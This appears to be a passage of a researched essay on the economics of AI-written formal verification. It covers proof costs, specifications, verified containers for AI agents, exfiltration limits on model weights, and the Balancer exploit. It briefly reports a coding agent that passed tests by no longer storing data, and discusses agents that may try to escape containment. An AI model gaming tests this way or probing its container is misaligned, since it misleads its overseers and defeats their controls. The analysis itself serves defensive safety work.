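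The guarantees also apply only to the chosen entry points, so a program that calls some other function in the same library gets no protection from them. They assume a model of Linux on RISC-V, a type of processor. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, adds that the programs used musl, a compact version of the C standard library, and quotes Anthropic and Theorem as saying that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with a different version, glibc. The proofs therefore cover a different binary from the one most people use. Fixing an error in the source code still helps everyone, because the error is likely to affect every processor.

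### From tokens to dollars

AI companies charge by the token, with separate prices for the tokens a model reads and writes. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* priced Claude Mythos Preview, a model for partners in a security programme, at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. The table uses these prices to estimate the cost of 180 million lines, assuming ten tokens per line. Each row adds an assumption to the one above it.

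| Assumption | Total | Per library | Per entry point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude writes each line once | $225,000 | $1,800 | $940 |
| It also reads 20 tokens for each one it writes | $1.1 million | $9,100 | $4,700 |
| It also discards nine lines for each one it keeps | $11.3 million | $91,000 | $47,000 |

These figures are illustrations, not taken from Anthropic's accounts, and a model at half the price would halve them. The first row is too low for real work, because models reread files and discard failed attempts, though it could still be too high if Claude wrote short programs that generated many of the lines. The line count is also uncertain. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, mentions a billion lines in the proof language Rocq for the same project, which would raise the first row to $1.25 million.

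Even the last row comes to about 6 cents per line of proof. The seL4 proof cost $22 per line at $1,000 a day, or about 350 times as much. If an AI-written proof needs ten times as many lines for the same property, the seL4 proof still cost about 35 times as much.

The published price of another AI prover supports this, although it is for mathematics. By November 2025, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* had solved 500 of the 660 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from a university mathematics competition, at an average cost of about $23 per solved problem and a maximum of $103. The company built the tool for verifying code, but a competition problem comes with a precise statement and has no surrounding software, so $23 is a poor estimate of the cost of verifying a component of a real system.

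### Proofs for the processors people use

Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 published a proof for x86, the processor family in most servers. The proof covers a complete run of a small Linux program that uses glibc, from launch to exit, and Leip believes it is the first published proof to do so. Leip dates the start of the project to mid-September 2026, so frontier models working under expert guidance took about six weeks to reach this stage.

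Moving from RISC-V to x86 adds a lot of proof work. Before a plain C program on x86 reaches its own first line, glibc typically runs about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl does on RISC-V. One start-up routine compares two pieces of text. The RISC-V version has 14 instructions, including four jumps, each of which can add a case to the proof. The x86 version that glibc selected for Zellic's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, because its programmers optimised it heavily for speed.

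Zellic's result covers only programs that run a single thread, or one sequence of instructions at a time, and have all their library code built in. It assumes that the program runs on the exact processor of the developers' test machine, that the system never refuses a request for memory, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. The theorem constrains how a run ends only if the run reaches the program's own code, so the program could still crash or get stuck during start-up. Later proofs about other software can reuse the formal description of x86, but the proof of one small program has little value for anybody who doesn't run it.

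Google DeepMind has gone further with a program that people do use. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified the reference library of the Signal messaging protocol in machine code for the ARM processors in most phones. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean. The theorems apply to the unmodified library and concern the protocol's purpose, for example that someone who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. People have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, or one line for every 250 lines of proof.

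A proof can also recover part of its cost by making faster code safe to use. Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental cryptography library that language models wrote entirely in assembly language, the human-readable form of machine instructions. Assembly can be very fast, but people find it hard to review. The developers, who also maintain widely used cryptographic libraries, place no limit on how aggressively the models optimise, but they accept a change only with proof that the code still computes the right function. The proof must also show that the running time is constant, so that an attacker can't learn anything about the secret key by timing the code. The library runs on six processor families, and people reviewed only its specifications.

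Keles concludes that AI has now made formal verification mainstream, as Kleppmann predicted. The results above support this as far as the technology goes. But they come mostly from AI developers, specialist firms and cryptography experts, and it is less clear that ordinary software teams have changed their habits.

### Proof burden

The proof burden of a piece of software is the cost of proving it correct divided by the cost of writing it. Both costs must use the same unit, such as dollars, hours or tokens, and the cost of writing should include the basic tests that any competent programmer would run. seL4's proof burden was about five if its factor of five describes the proof alone, or about four if the factor also includes the programming.

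For example, an AI company might need a 2,000-line gateway that controls which files and network addresses an agent can reach. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools.) Suppose programmers write ten lines a day, which is consistent with seL4's ratio of five, and everyone costs $1,000 a day. The code takes 200 days and costs $200,000. At half a day per line, the proof takes 1,000 days and costs $1 million, so the proof burden is 5.

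If a language model writes both the code and the proof at the 6.25 cents per line implied by the last row of the table, the code costs $125. With 23 lines of proof per line of code, the proof has 46,000 lines and costs $2,875, so the proof burden is 23. The proof is 350 times cheaper than before, but the burden has more than quadrupled because AI has cut the cost of writing code even more.

For a bank that needs one gateway, the total cost matters, and $2,875 is trivial. Ten days of a specialist's time to review the specification would cost more than three times as much. But for a company that produces millions of lines of code with AI, the relative cost matters more, because a competitor that skips the proofs can ship 24 times as much code for the same money. A falling price therefore doesn't ensure that a larger share of software comes with a proof. To track the relative cost, developers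 would have to record their spending on code and on proofs separately, because a count of proof lines doesn't measure it.

### What a verified container can and cannot do

The software around a model can act as a container that controls which files the model can open, which programs it can start and where it can send data. This software also has to process uploaded images, archives, web pages and other outside input, often with libraries like those in OSS-Fuzz. A single memory error in such a library can let a malicious file take over the container despite its access rules, so both the libraries and the rules need assurance.

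The seL4 kernel is an example of a container for untrusted software. Klein and colleagues describe a Boeing helicopter that flew on seL4 in a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The engineers put the critical functions in some compartments and an ordinary Linux system, with all its likely bugs, in another. The kernel's proofs cover integrity, which means that no compartment can change data without permission, and confidentiality, which means that one compartment's data cannot leak to another through the system's stored state. A team of professional attackers started with full control of the Linux compartment and still could not break out or disrupt the rest of the system. The same team had successfully attacked the earlier versions of the programme's vehicles.

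An AI agent can take the place of Linux in this arrangement. Let $C$ be the container, $m$ any sequence of outputs that the model might produce, and $P$ the set of permitted actions. The theorem one wants is

$$\text{for every } m, \quad \mathrm{actions}(C, m) \subseteq P.$$

The proof makes no assumption about $m$, so it holds whether the model is helpful, confused, or trying to escape. It also stays valid when the developer retrains the model, whereas a proof about the network's weights has to be redone each time. The owner needs a new proof only when the container changes, so one payment can cover many generations of models.

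For the same reason, the theorem gives no information about what the model will do. It is true for every possible $m$, so proving it doesn't make any particular $m$ more or less likely. Suppose an agent at a pharmacy may read one customer's file and send that customer messages. A verified container can guarantee that the agent never opens another file or writes to a stranger. The agent could still tell the customer to take ten times the prescribed dose without leaving $P$ or making the theorem false.

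The guarantee also depends on how well the formal description matches the real container. The seL4 proofs assume that the hardware works as described, and they do not rule out timing leaks, where one compartment learns a secret from how long another takes. With AI-written proofs, the description can also be wrong. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case where Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed fixes, some for race conditions (errors that depend on the timing of parallel tasks). Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but point out that such a run does not show the code to be correct, because a checked proof covers only its own model of the code and its own specification.

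Even with a perfect description, someone has to choose $P$. The pharmacy could prevent the bad advice by removing the agent's permission to send messages, but then the agent could no longer answer customers. The pharmacy could instead allow only messages that a pharmacist has approved, and the container could enforce that rule with a proof. The safety of the advice would then depend on the pharmacist.

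## Are skilled people and good specifications now the main cost?

In the 2,000-line gateway example, ten days of specialist review cost $10,000. That is less than 1% of the $1.21 million total when people write the code and the proof by hand, but 77% of the $13,000 total when AI writes both. So for small, well-defined software, the people who decide what to prove are probably already the main cost. But nobody knows how to write a specification for much of what worries people about AI.

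### How scarce are the experts?

Nobody seems to have published a count of the people who can specify and prove software, so the evidence is indirect. *High Voltage*, from the formal methods company Galois, describes a "human bottleneck", because even a modest program can take experts years to verify. Suppose, as a pure guess, that 2,000 people in the world could write proofs at the seL4 team's pace. The 180 million lines of proof that Claude wrote for open-source libraries would have taken all of them nine years.

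AI can let one expert do far more. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that one person, using consumer AI subscriptions, took five weeks to build a verified system, from the application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. Earlier systems of this kind took expert teams years. The paper argues that proof checking now speeds up development, because without it nobody could safely use so much AI-written code. But this is a single case, and the person was a formal-methods specialist, so it doesn't show that an ordinary programmer could do the same.

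The *High Voltage* project, paid for by the research institute RAND, is a more controlled trial. Galois and another company, Math, Inc., are each trying to verify about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel that set up connections in WireGuard, a protocol for private networks. At seL4's rate of half a person-day per line, the job would take 600 person-days, but the project aims for days or weeks. If it fails, the teams will document where the tools or models fell short. WireGuard already has a protocol specification, so success would show that proof has become cheap but would reveal little about the cost of deciding what to prove.

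Experts also have to describe programming languages and processors formally before anyone can prove things about real programs. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* says that the field has dozens of incompatible formal versions of C, so proofs based on different versions can rarely be combined. AI can help write these descriptions, but people still have to agree on which one to build on.

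### Which parts of the AI stack can people specify?

*Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), an online discussion page from Society Speaks, introduces a study of whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. The answer depends partly on which properties of that infrastructure people can state precisely, and some of those properties are simple.

For example, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes verified network equipment that stops a machine or an AI agent from uploading more than a set amount of data. The specification is a single inequality: the bytes sent in a day never exceed a limit $B$. The limit works without a definition of "theft". A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is 800 gigabytes. If $B$ is one gigabyte, a thief would need more than two years to copy the model out through that connection, or less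 if the thief could compress it. The same agenda proposes verified audit logs, where the specification would be that every action leaves a record that nobody can alter later.

It is harder to prove that software keeps each customer's data separate, but that requirement can still be stated. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project that aims to build verified software for serving language models, where many customers' queries share one graphics processor. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the project. In its call for proposals, ARIA asked for production-ready components with machine-checked proofs, on the principle that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI".

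Cheaper proofs remove only some of the obstacles to formal verification. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes its rarity to missing tools, the cost of using existing tools, and the risk that nobody adopts the verified code. Of these, AI has most clearly reduced the cost of using the tools. Adoption still depends on whether operators will replace software that already works for them.

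### Why most software has no specification

In *Specifications Don't Exist* (Galois, 2025), Mike Dodds distinguishes expensive problems from difficult ones by imagining that aliens will destroy humanity unless it verifies a piece of software within a year. If the aliens choose GCC, a widely used compiler, humanity can hire warehouses of mathematicians and probably succeed. Researchers already know what theorem to prove because they have verified a smaller compiler, CompCert. But the mathematicians couldn't start on a web browser, because nobody can say precisely what a browser is supposed to do.

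Dodds notes that useful specifications tend to be mathematically clean and easy to reason about. They describe what happens at a clear boundary between the system and everything else. Designers and users agree on them, and they change little when the system does. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers (programs that read structured data) and small operating-system kernels meet these conditions and account for most of the field's successes. Dodds calls them a tiny, unrepresentative niche. Developers of other software have manuals, slides and test cases, which are informal and may conflict. In an old system, the existing behaviour may be the only specification, so any change violates it.

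Dodds hypothesizes that once a good specification exists, verification is "not difficult, merely expensive". If that is right, AI has made the GCC task much cheaper, while the browser task is about as hard as before.

The title is too strong for partial specifications, though. Dodds's example is Rust, a programming language whose compiler rules out memory errors in ordinary code, whatever the program is for. The no-crash theorems about open-source libraries also didn't require specifying everything an image library should do. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the developer of the testing tool Hypothesis describes a similar shortcut, in which users state properties that should always hold and test the code against them without writing a full specification. So a browser's owner can buy proofs that its parsers never corrupt memory and that its encryption is correct, but not a proof that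 the browser as a whole does what users want.

Specifying a "harmless" language model is more like specifying the browser than the compiler. Users disagree about which replies are harmful, current events can change which ones are, and the harm often occurs outside the system.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Even a clean specification can miss its purpose. A file compressor should make files smaller and let the user recover them exactly. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, describes lean-zip, a compression program whose developers proved the recovery property in Lean. For every file $x$,

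$$\mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(x)) = x.$$

Suppose a company gives an AI only this specification and asks for a program with a proof. The AI could write a compressor and a decompressor that both return every file unchanged. The equation then holds for every $x$ and the checker accepts the proof, but the compressor never makes a file smaller.

The company might add that the compressed file must never be longer than the original, but the useless program would still pass. It might then require every file to become shorter, but no program can do that. There are $2^n$ files of $n$ bits and only $2^n - 1$ shorter ones, so two files would have to share a compressed version, and no decompressor could restore both. The company wants typical files to become shorter, so someone has to specify which files are typical. It probably also wants other people's software to open the compressed files,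 which requires a formal description of the file format.

Lorica also mentions a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The change passed the tests because they didn't check for storage. A proof would have prevented this only if someone had thought to include storage in the specification.

### Can anyone specify physical or social safety?

Even a perfect proof leaves a gap between the specification and the world, as Quinn Dougherty describes in *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*. People disagree about how far anyone can close this gap.

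Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that powerful AI should run only on systems with proofs of safety, and their examples included machines that make DNA. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to physical things such as drones and viruses. Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check that its landing software was free of certain internal errors. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

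Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced whole-cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a minimal cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so simulating one for a year would take about a billion billion times as much work, even if human cells were as simple. The simulation would also need initial measurements. Google's researchers produced 1.4 petabytes of data when they mapped a millionth of a human brain, so a whole brain at that resolution would take about a billion terabytes. Dickson considers misinformation even harder, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone posts it out of context, and nobody knows in advance whose minds to model.

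Omohundro replied that the aim is to make infrastructure safe against AI attacks by modelling it formally and designing it so that a specified class of attackers provably cannot break specified safety criteria. People can already do this, but it is so laborious that they attempt it only when the stakes are high. Omohundro expected AI to make the work quick and cheap, and that forecast has held up well for software. Omohundro also argued that known physics fully describes everyday events and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models. But calculating from the laws of physics can still take too much computation, and engineers' simplified models give estimates whose errors someone has to measure.

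Omohundro's list of targets includes software without security holes, which people can specify, and social mechanisms that are not vulnerable to manipulation, which someone could specify only after defining manipulation.

A commenter on Dickson's essay made a better objection, that the essay attacks a more ambitious proposal than the one on offer. It is possible to build a DNA synthesizer that provably will not make certain listed pathogens without simulating a body. The specification is that the machine never makes a sequence containing anything on a list of dangerous stretches of DNA. Checking this is a matter of matching text, and an ordinary software proof can cover the program that does the matching. A dangerous sequence would still get through if it were missing from the list or sufficiently altered. Dickson is right that such a proof doesn't establish that the machine's products are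 harmless, but a machine with this narrower guarantee could still stop many attempts at misuse.

Dickson also describes supporters as wanting failure rates of zero, but Dalrymple and colleagues would accept an upper bound on the probability of failure. Dickson's doubts about world models apply to that bound too.

### Which objections have cheaper proofs answered?

| Objection | What it rests on | Effect of cheap AI-written proofs |
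|---|---|---|
| Verifying a large compiler takes too many specialists | Cost of proof | Largely removes it |
| Nobody has written proofs of physical safety, although they would be valuable | Partly cost, partly modelling | Weakens it |
| A browser has no complete specification | Agreement on what the system should do | Helps only with partial properties |
| Nobody can model a body or a society precisely | Knowledge and computing power | Almost none |
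| Nobody has the measurements to start such a model | Data collection | None |
| A user can't tell whether the proof describes the actual machine | Inspection | None, though other techniques help |

In the table's second objection, Dickson argues that if proofs of physical safety were remotely practical, people would already have some. Their absence was better evidence of impracticality when a line of proof cost $22. If they are still missing after several years of cheap AI provers, the modelling will more likely be the reason.

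The last objection has weakened somewhat for hosted models. Dickson wrote that chatbot users cannot know whether a proof matches the system they are connected to. Cryptographic proofs of inference now let them check that a reply came from a particular committed model. For a physical machine, someone still has to inspect the hardware repeatedly.

Dickson accepted that AI would help with proving but expected little help with modelling before superintelligence. ARIA is betting otherwise. Its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* aims to use AI to expand the speed, scale and scope of both mathematical modelling and verification. Better models could make physical guarantees tighter, but people would still have to test the models against the real world.

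Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, treats proof as one of several layers of defence and considers proofs about the trained network a nonstarter. Omohundro, by Dougherty's account, would rather close the gap between the specification and the real world than rely fully on such layers. The layered approach is safer for a buyer because it doesn't require anyone to close that gap first.

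### Who reviews a specification that AI wrote?

AI can also draft specifications, which saves typing, but the drafts then need checking. Tolmach and Klaus write that as proofs get cheaper, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. Their employer sells verification services, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but the gateway's costs also support it. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) adds that AI can help produce formal evidence, but someone must be able to inspect it independently.

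Suppose an AI writes this rule for the pharmacy's container: for every request, the agent may open only the file whose customer number appears in the request. The rule is precise and easy to prove. But if customers type the number themselves, anyone can read a stranger's file by typing the stranger's number. The rule should use the logged-in account's customer number. A proof specialist who doesn't know where the number comes from could miss the mistake. The pharmacy's staff would know, but most of them can't read Lean. The review therefore needs both kinds of knowledge, usually from two people. A second AI can help, but if it shares the first one's misunderstanding, it will approve the error.

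Automatic checks can miss serious errors in a specification. Type-checking confirms only that the parts of a formal statement fit together, much as a grammar checker does for a sentence. If the compressor's specification said "for some file" instead of "for every file", it would still type-check, but a program that recovered only the empty file would satisfy it. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) is about evaluating generated specifications more fully.

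Reviewers can use AI to find such errors faster. They can ask an AI model for the least useful program that meets the specification. For the compressor, it would soon produce the program that does nothing. Tolmach and Klaus point out that a formal model can serve as a reference for fuzzing and regression tests, so reviewers can also run it beside the real system on many inputs and look for differences. Both methods give reviewers concrete cases to judge instead of pages of logic.

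In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object to machine-made proofs more generally. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that a theorem becomes credible only after people have read, criticised and used it. They now say that OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 will overwhelm the limited supply of human attention. This overstates the problem for software, because the buyer can let the checker verify the proof, but the objection applies fully to the specification.

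The amount of review varies greatly. The no-crash theorems all have nearly the same form, so an expert can check that form once and then look at each short entry point. If each of the 239 entry points takes half a day, which is a guess, the review takes about 120 days and costs $120,000 at $1,000 a day. The proofs cost between $225,000 and $11.3 million under the earlier token assumptions, so computing may still be the larger expense.

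To rely on Google DeepMind's proof for the Signal library, people have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description. If a specialist can review 100 lines a day, which is also a guess, one full review costs $260,000. Under the same token assumptions, excluding the unrealistically low one, the 6.5 million lines of proof would cost between $41,000 and $406,000. The review could therefore cost anywhere from about two-thirds as much as the proof to about six times as much. A second reviewer would add another $260,000.

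Later projects can reuse part of that work. If 20,000 of the 26,000 lines described the processor, the next library for the same processor would have only about 6,000 new lines to review, which would cost $60,000. The owner also has to pay for another review whenever the intended use changes. If the pharmacy starts letting parents manage their children's prescriptions, a rule that allows access only to the logged-in customer's file is no longer right, even though its proof is still valid.

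## When is a guarantee worth its price?

A guarantee is worth buying if the failures it prevents would cost more than it does. AI-written proofs are now cheap enough to make many more guarantees worthwhile, but only against failures that someone can specify. Nearly all of the harm people worry about from a general chatbot can't be specified, so even a free proof about its replies would be worth little.

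### The rule

Let $p$ be the chance that a system fails even after good testing. It has two parts:

$$p = p_s + p_r.$$

Here $p_s$ is the chance of a failure that the specification rules out, and $p_r$ is the residual risk. If a failure costs $L$, a proof saves $p_s L$ on average and does nothing about $p_r L$. The guarantee is worth buying when

$$p_s L > C,$$

where $C$ is its extra cost over the next best safeguard.

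For the 2,000-line gateway, the AI-written proof and the specification review cost $12,875 together. If a breach would cost the bank $5 million, they pay for themselves when the proof has more than a 0.26% chance of preventing one over the gateway's life. When people wrote the proof by hand, the bill was $1.01 million and that chance had to exceed 20%.

The next best safeguard may prevent some of the same failures. Suppose the bank could spend $5,000 on monitoring that would stop half of those breaches. The proof would then cost $7,875 more than the monitoring, but it would add protection against only the other half of the breaches, so the threshold would rise to 0.32%.

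Many AI products run in several copies and change over time. With $N$ copies in use for $T$ years, and $p_s$ as the chance per copy per year, the rule becomes

$$N T p_s L > F + T u R + N T g.$$

$F$ is the one-off cost of the specification, proof and review. The developer updates the system $u$ times a year and pays $R$ to prove each new version. $g$ is the yearly value of any performance that each copy loses by being made provable. $F$ and $R$ are easier to justify when they are spread over more copies, but $g$ isn't, because every copy loses the same amount.

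Lost performance can easily be the largest cost. One of the certified CIFAR-10 networks described earlier was over 11.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary ones. If a copy with that loss of accuracy makes a million decisions a year and each extra error costs one cent, $g$ is at least $1,150 a year. With 10,000 copies, the total is at least $11.5 million a year, far more than the computing bill. But a guarantee can also improve performance. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) reports that the verified compiler CompCert let Airbus cut the worst-case running time of some of its software by 12%.

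### Three cases

The amounts in this table are illustrative, apart from the value of a life behind the aircraft figures.

| | Collision-avoidance network | Hiring filter | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 5,000 aircraft, 10 years | One employer, one year | One service, one year |
| Expected loss after good testing | $7.1 million | $250,000 | $100 million |
| Part that the specification covers | $2.84 million | $100,000 | About zero |
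| Extra cost of the guarantee | $1.5 million | $40,000 | Unknown |
| Deciding variable | Number of aircraft | Whose losses the buyer counts | What anyone can specify |

For the aircraft, suppose the network causes one fatal collision every 10 million aircraft-years and each collision kills 100 people. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives a value of $14.2 million per death prevented. This value reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their own chance of dying by one in 100,000, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, a collision costs $1.42 billion, and the fleet's expected loss over ten years is $7.1 million.

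If the specification covers 40% of that, the guarantee saves $568 per aircraft. The other 60% comes from faulty sensors, pilots who ignore the advice, and other causes outside the proof. Running the verifier on networks like ACAS Xu costs about a dollar, so nearly all of the $1.5 million pays for people to write, check and document the specification. That cost is the same for a fleet of any size, and the savings cover it once the fleet reaches about 2,640 aircraft.

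The collision rate is the least well-supported number in this case. The developer would need about 30 million aircraft-years without a collision to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than one in 10 million. The guarantee saves $28.4 million if the true rate is ten times higher, but only $284,000 if it is ten times lower, in which case it isn't worth buying.

The hiring filter is a small network that scores applications. Its specification might be that a career break of up to two years, all else equal, never lowers the score. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the filter breaks this rule despite testing, and that 400 applicants would then lose $5,000 each. The expected loss is $100,000. The guarantee costs $40,000 a year because the employer retrains the filter often, so it is worth its price if the buyer counts everyone's losses. But an employer that bears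 only 5% of the losses, through complaints and settlements, would expect to save only $5,000 and would decline. It would have to bear 40% to break even.

A cheaper option for the employer is to delete employment dates from the filter's input. The score then can't depend on a career break, and nobody needs a verifier to confirm that. But the score can also no longer reflect how long an applicant spent in each job.

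With the chatbot, neither the price nor the number of users matters much, because without a specification of a harmless reply, a proof covers almost none of the $100 million of expected harm. Money is better spent on the software around the chatbot. If 1% of the harm came from agents reaching files they shouldn't, and a proof of the gateway prevented half of that, it would save $500,000 a year for an initial cost of $12,875. The operator should buy that proof at once, but would still have $99.5 million of expected harm to deal with in other ways.

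### How safety regulators change the sum

A regulator can require a safeguard that costs more than the harm it prevents. Under British health and safety law, an employer must reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the court held that an employer may reject a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In terms of the rule, the employer must buy the guarantee unless

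$$C > k\,p_s L,$$

where $k$ is the number of times by which cost may exceed benefit before the disproportion counts as gross.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has no formula for $k$ and judges each case separately, but its inspectors have rules of thumb from the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. They use a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

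Suppose an aviation regulator applied those factors to a fleet of 500 aircraft with the same collision-avoidance network. The guarantee would prevent $284,000 of expected loss at a cost of $1.5 million, a ratio of 5.3. The operator could refuse it if the regulator classed the risk as low, but would have to buy it if the regulator classed the risk as high. So the regulator's classification can matter more than any of the engineering estimates. (Combining an American value of life with British factors is only for illustration.)

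HSE also adjusts for time, because a proof costs money now and prevents losses for years. It discounts costs at 3.5% a year but health and safety benefits at an effective 1.5%, on the view that people value safety more as they grow richer. Preventing £1 million of harm ten years from now is worth about £862,000 today at 1.5%, compared with about £709,000 at 3.5%. If someone uses such a calculation to reject a safeguard, HSE expects them to show how the result changes with the assumptions. The calculation can't be the whole argument or justify falling below established good practice.

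The test is disputed in Britain. According to Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, a court has called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, and a government taskforce on nuclear regulation recommended in November 2025 that the law require only what is proportionate. The UK government responded in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) by promising instead to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, aiming to finish by the end of 2026. If a definition brought $k$ close to 1, the ordinary rule would apply again, and the operator of 500 aircraft could refuse the guarantee at either level of risk.

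### The Balancer loss

Balancer is a cryptocurrency exchange that runs as a set of programs on blockchains. On 3 November 2025, an attacker took $128.64 million from it in under 30 minutes (Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025, *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation*). Several firms had audited the code, and the verification company Certora had proved some of its properties in 2022.

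The exchange consists of pools, each holding a few kinds of token that users can swap for one another. People who deposit tokens receive pool tokens, which represent their shares. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) describes two properties that the company had proved about the pools: users' pool tokens never add up to more than the total supply, and nobody can create pool tokens without adding assets to the pool. The attacker exploited the way swaps round their results, which neither property restricts.

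To price a swap, the program multiplied the requested amount by a conversion factor and rounded down to a whole number of the token's smallest unit. Dropping the fraction makes no practical difference to a request of billions of units, but if the factor is 1.1, a request of 9 units gives 9.9, which is rounded down to 9, about 9% too low. The attacker first swapped out almost all of one token, leaving only 8 or 9 units in the pool, and then made dozens of tiny swaps in a single transaction. Each rounding error lowered the calculated value of the pool and therefore the price of its pool tokens, which the attacker bought cheaply and redeemed at full value.

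People had noticed the rounding. A comment in the code reads "the impact of this rounding is expected to be minimal". In October 2021, the security company Trail of Bits reported a problem with the same arithmetic when it reviewed a different type of pool. The reviewers couldn't tell whether anyone could exploit the problem, so they marked its severity as undetermined, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). In 2022, the company reviewed the type of pool that the attacker later robbed, but that review excluded the arithmetic library.

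Certora has since identified two properties that would have exposed the error: nobody can profit by swapping a token for another and back again, and no operation lowers the value of a pool token. Even at a 1% chance of such a theft, checking either one would have been worth up to $1.28 million. But the rule depends on someone imagining the failure beforehand, and the programmers thought that the rounding hardly mattered, so an honest estimate at the time would have put the chance near zero.

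The final loss is hard to express as one number. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts reported recoveries at about $45 million of the more than $125 million lost by Balancer and copies of it run by others. The Block's *Balancer Labs to shut down after $128 million exploit* (2026) reports that the company behind the exchange is closing, a loss that the stolen sum doesn't include. Balancer also proposed requiring depositors to release it from liability before claiming a share of about $8 million in rescued funds.

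Nethermind, another company that sells verification, uses industry-wide losses to argue for more of it. Its *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* estimates that code errors caused $500 million to $700 million of cryptocurrency losses in 2025, while the industry spent less than $100 million on formal verification. That comparison doesn't establish that more verification would pay for itself, because the rule counts only the losses that the next proof would prevent. Balancer, which had already paid for proofs, accounts for about a fifth of the code losses. Nethermind does acknowledge that proof isn't worth its cost for most software, and that about 80% of the year's losses began outside the code, for example with stolen keys.

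A larger theft in April 2026 was of that kind. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) reports that the program holding the money worked exactly as designed. The attacker had compromised the single outside party that the program relied on to approve messages. For that failure, $p_s$ was zero for any specification of the program alone.

### Other ways to spend the money

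More testing is usually the first alternative to consider. Trail of Bits considers fuzzing the most effective way to check properties like Balancer's. It recommends adding formal verification and using fuzzing to test whatever the formal model simplifies. Both methods need the same list of properties, so much of the money spent on a specification is useful even if no proof follows. However, tests can find an error without showing how much it matters. Trail of Bits points out that a loss of one tiny unit looks harmless when a fuzzer first reports it.

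Monitoring can stop failures that nobody specified, if it is fast enough and someone has the power to act. During the Balancer attack, automatic emergency controls triggered within 20 minutes of the first alert, according to Rekt's *Balancer*. A minute later, every newer pool that Balancer could pause was frozen. But the time limit for pausing older pools had expired, so nobody could stop withdrawals from them.

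A limit on how fast money can leave works without an alert. Trail of Bits recommends such limits along with delays and pause functions. If the program had allowed at most $5 million to leave in any hour, a half-hour attack could not have taken more than $5 million, whatever bug the attacker had found. Such a limit reduces $L$ for both specified and unspecified failures, and it is simple enough to prove correct at low cost. However, honest customers sometimes have to wait for their money.

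A developer can also leave the complicated network unproved and add a simple verified controller that takes over when the system gets close to danger. In an aircraft, the controller might command a climb or descent once another plane comes within a set time of collision. The proof has to show that the takeover happens early enough for the manoeuvre to work. It doesn't depend on the network's weights, so retraining needs no new proof and $R$ falls to zero. If the controller takes over too readily, it interrupts flights unnecessarily, which raises $g$.

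This approach requires a precise description of danger and a safe action that is always available. Aircraft designers can often provide both. A chatbot can refuse, which is fairly safe, but nobody can specify exactly when it should. A hiring filter can pass doubtful cases to a recruiter, but the recruiter's decisions haven't been proven fair either.

Sometimes the best choice is not to deploy the system, even when the guarantee is worth its price. Suppose the hiring filter saves $150,000 a year in recruiters' time. With the guarantee, which costs $40,000 a year, it still causes $150,000 a year of expected harm that the specification doesn't cover. The harm and the price of the guarantee together exceed the savings by $40,000 a year. The filter is still the better choice if recruiters working without it would cause applicants more than $40,000 a year of harm through unfair rejections.

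### NIST's argument for continuous monitoring

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. NIST concluded that organisations should keep searching for weaknesses and updating their defences. If the theorem holds as NIST describes it, no amount of money could buy a complete guarantee for a chatbot's guardrails.

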